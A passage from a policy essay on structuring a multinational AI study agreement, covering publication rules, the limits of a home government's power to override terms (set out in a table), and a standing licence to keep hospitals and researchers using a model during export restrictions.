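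Members should also agree on publication rules in advance. Each could have 30 days to correct errors and identify sensitive details under the disclosure rules, but no veto over the conclusions. A government that leaves could remove its name from the paper, but its data would stay in the results. If members can't agree on what the results mean, they could publish the same estimates with separate interpretations.

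A home government could still override parts of every term.

| Term | What the home government could still do | What would be harder for it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Order a company to end access immediately | Deny that it had broken the agreement |
| Retained data | Stop new deposits; claim control over restricted technology in copies abroad | Recall counts and averages that partners already hold |
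| Several sources of models | Restrict all of its own companies at once | Restrict companies based elsewhere |
| Open-weight fallback | Forbid its own hospitals to use the model | Delete copies in other countries |
| Common fund | Refuse future payments | Take back money that a body abroad already holds |
| Publication rights | Silence its own institute; classify records still at home | Stop other members from publishing their results |

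A binding treaty would make some of these steps harder, but governments can leave treaties too, and several generations of models could be released before one is negotiated. A short agreement between institutes is quicker to reach, and most of its protection comes from where the data, money and models are held rather than from court enforcement.

The home government could grant the study a standing licence, a protection its partners can't create for themselves. The licence would name the hospitals and researchers in advance and let them keep using the model during a general restriction, unless officials found a safety reason to stop them too. Lutnick's list in June did something similar for American organisations, but it came two weeks after the cut-off. Washington could revoke a standing licence at any time, but it would have to decide to stop the study, because a general order would no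 longer do so incidentally.
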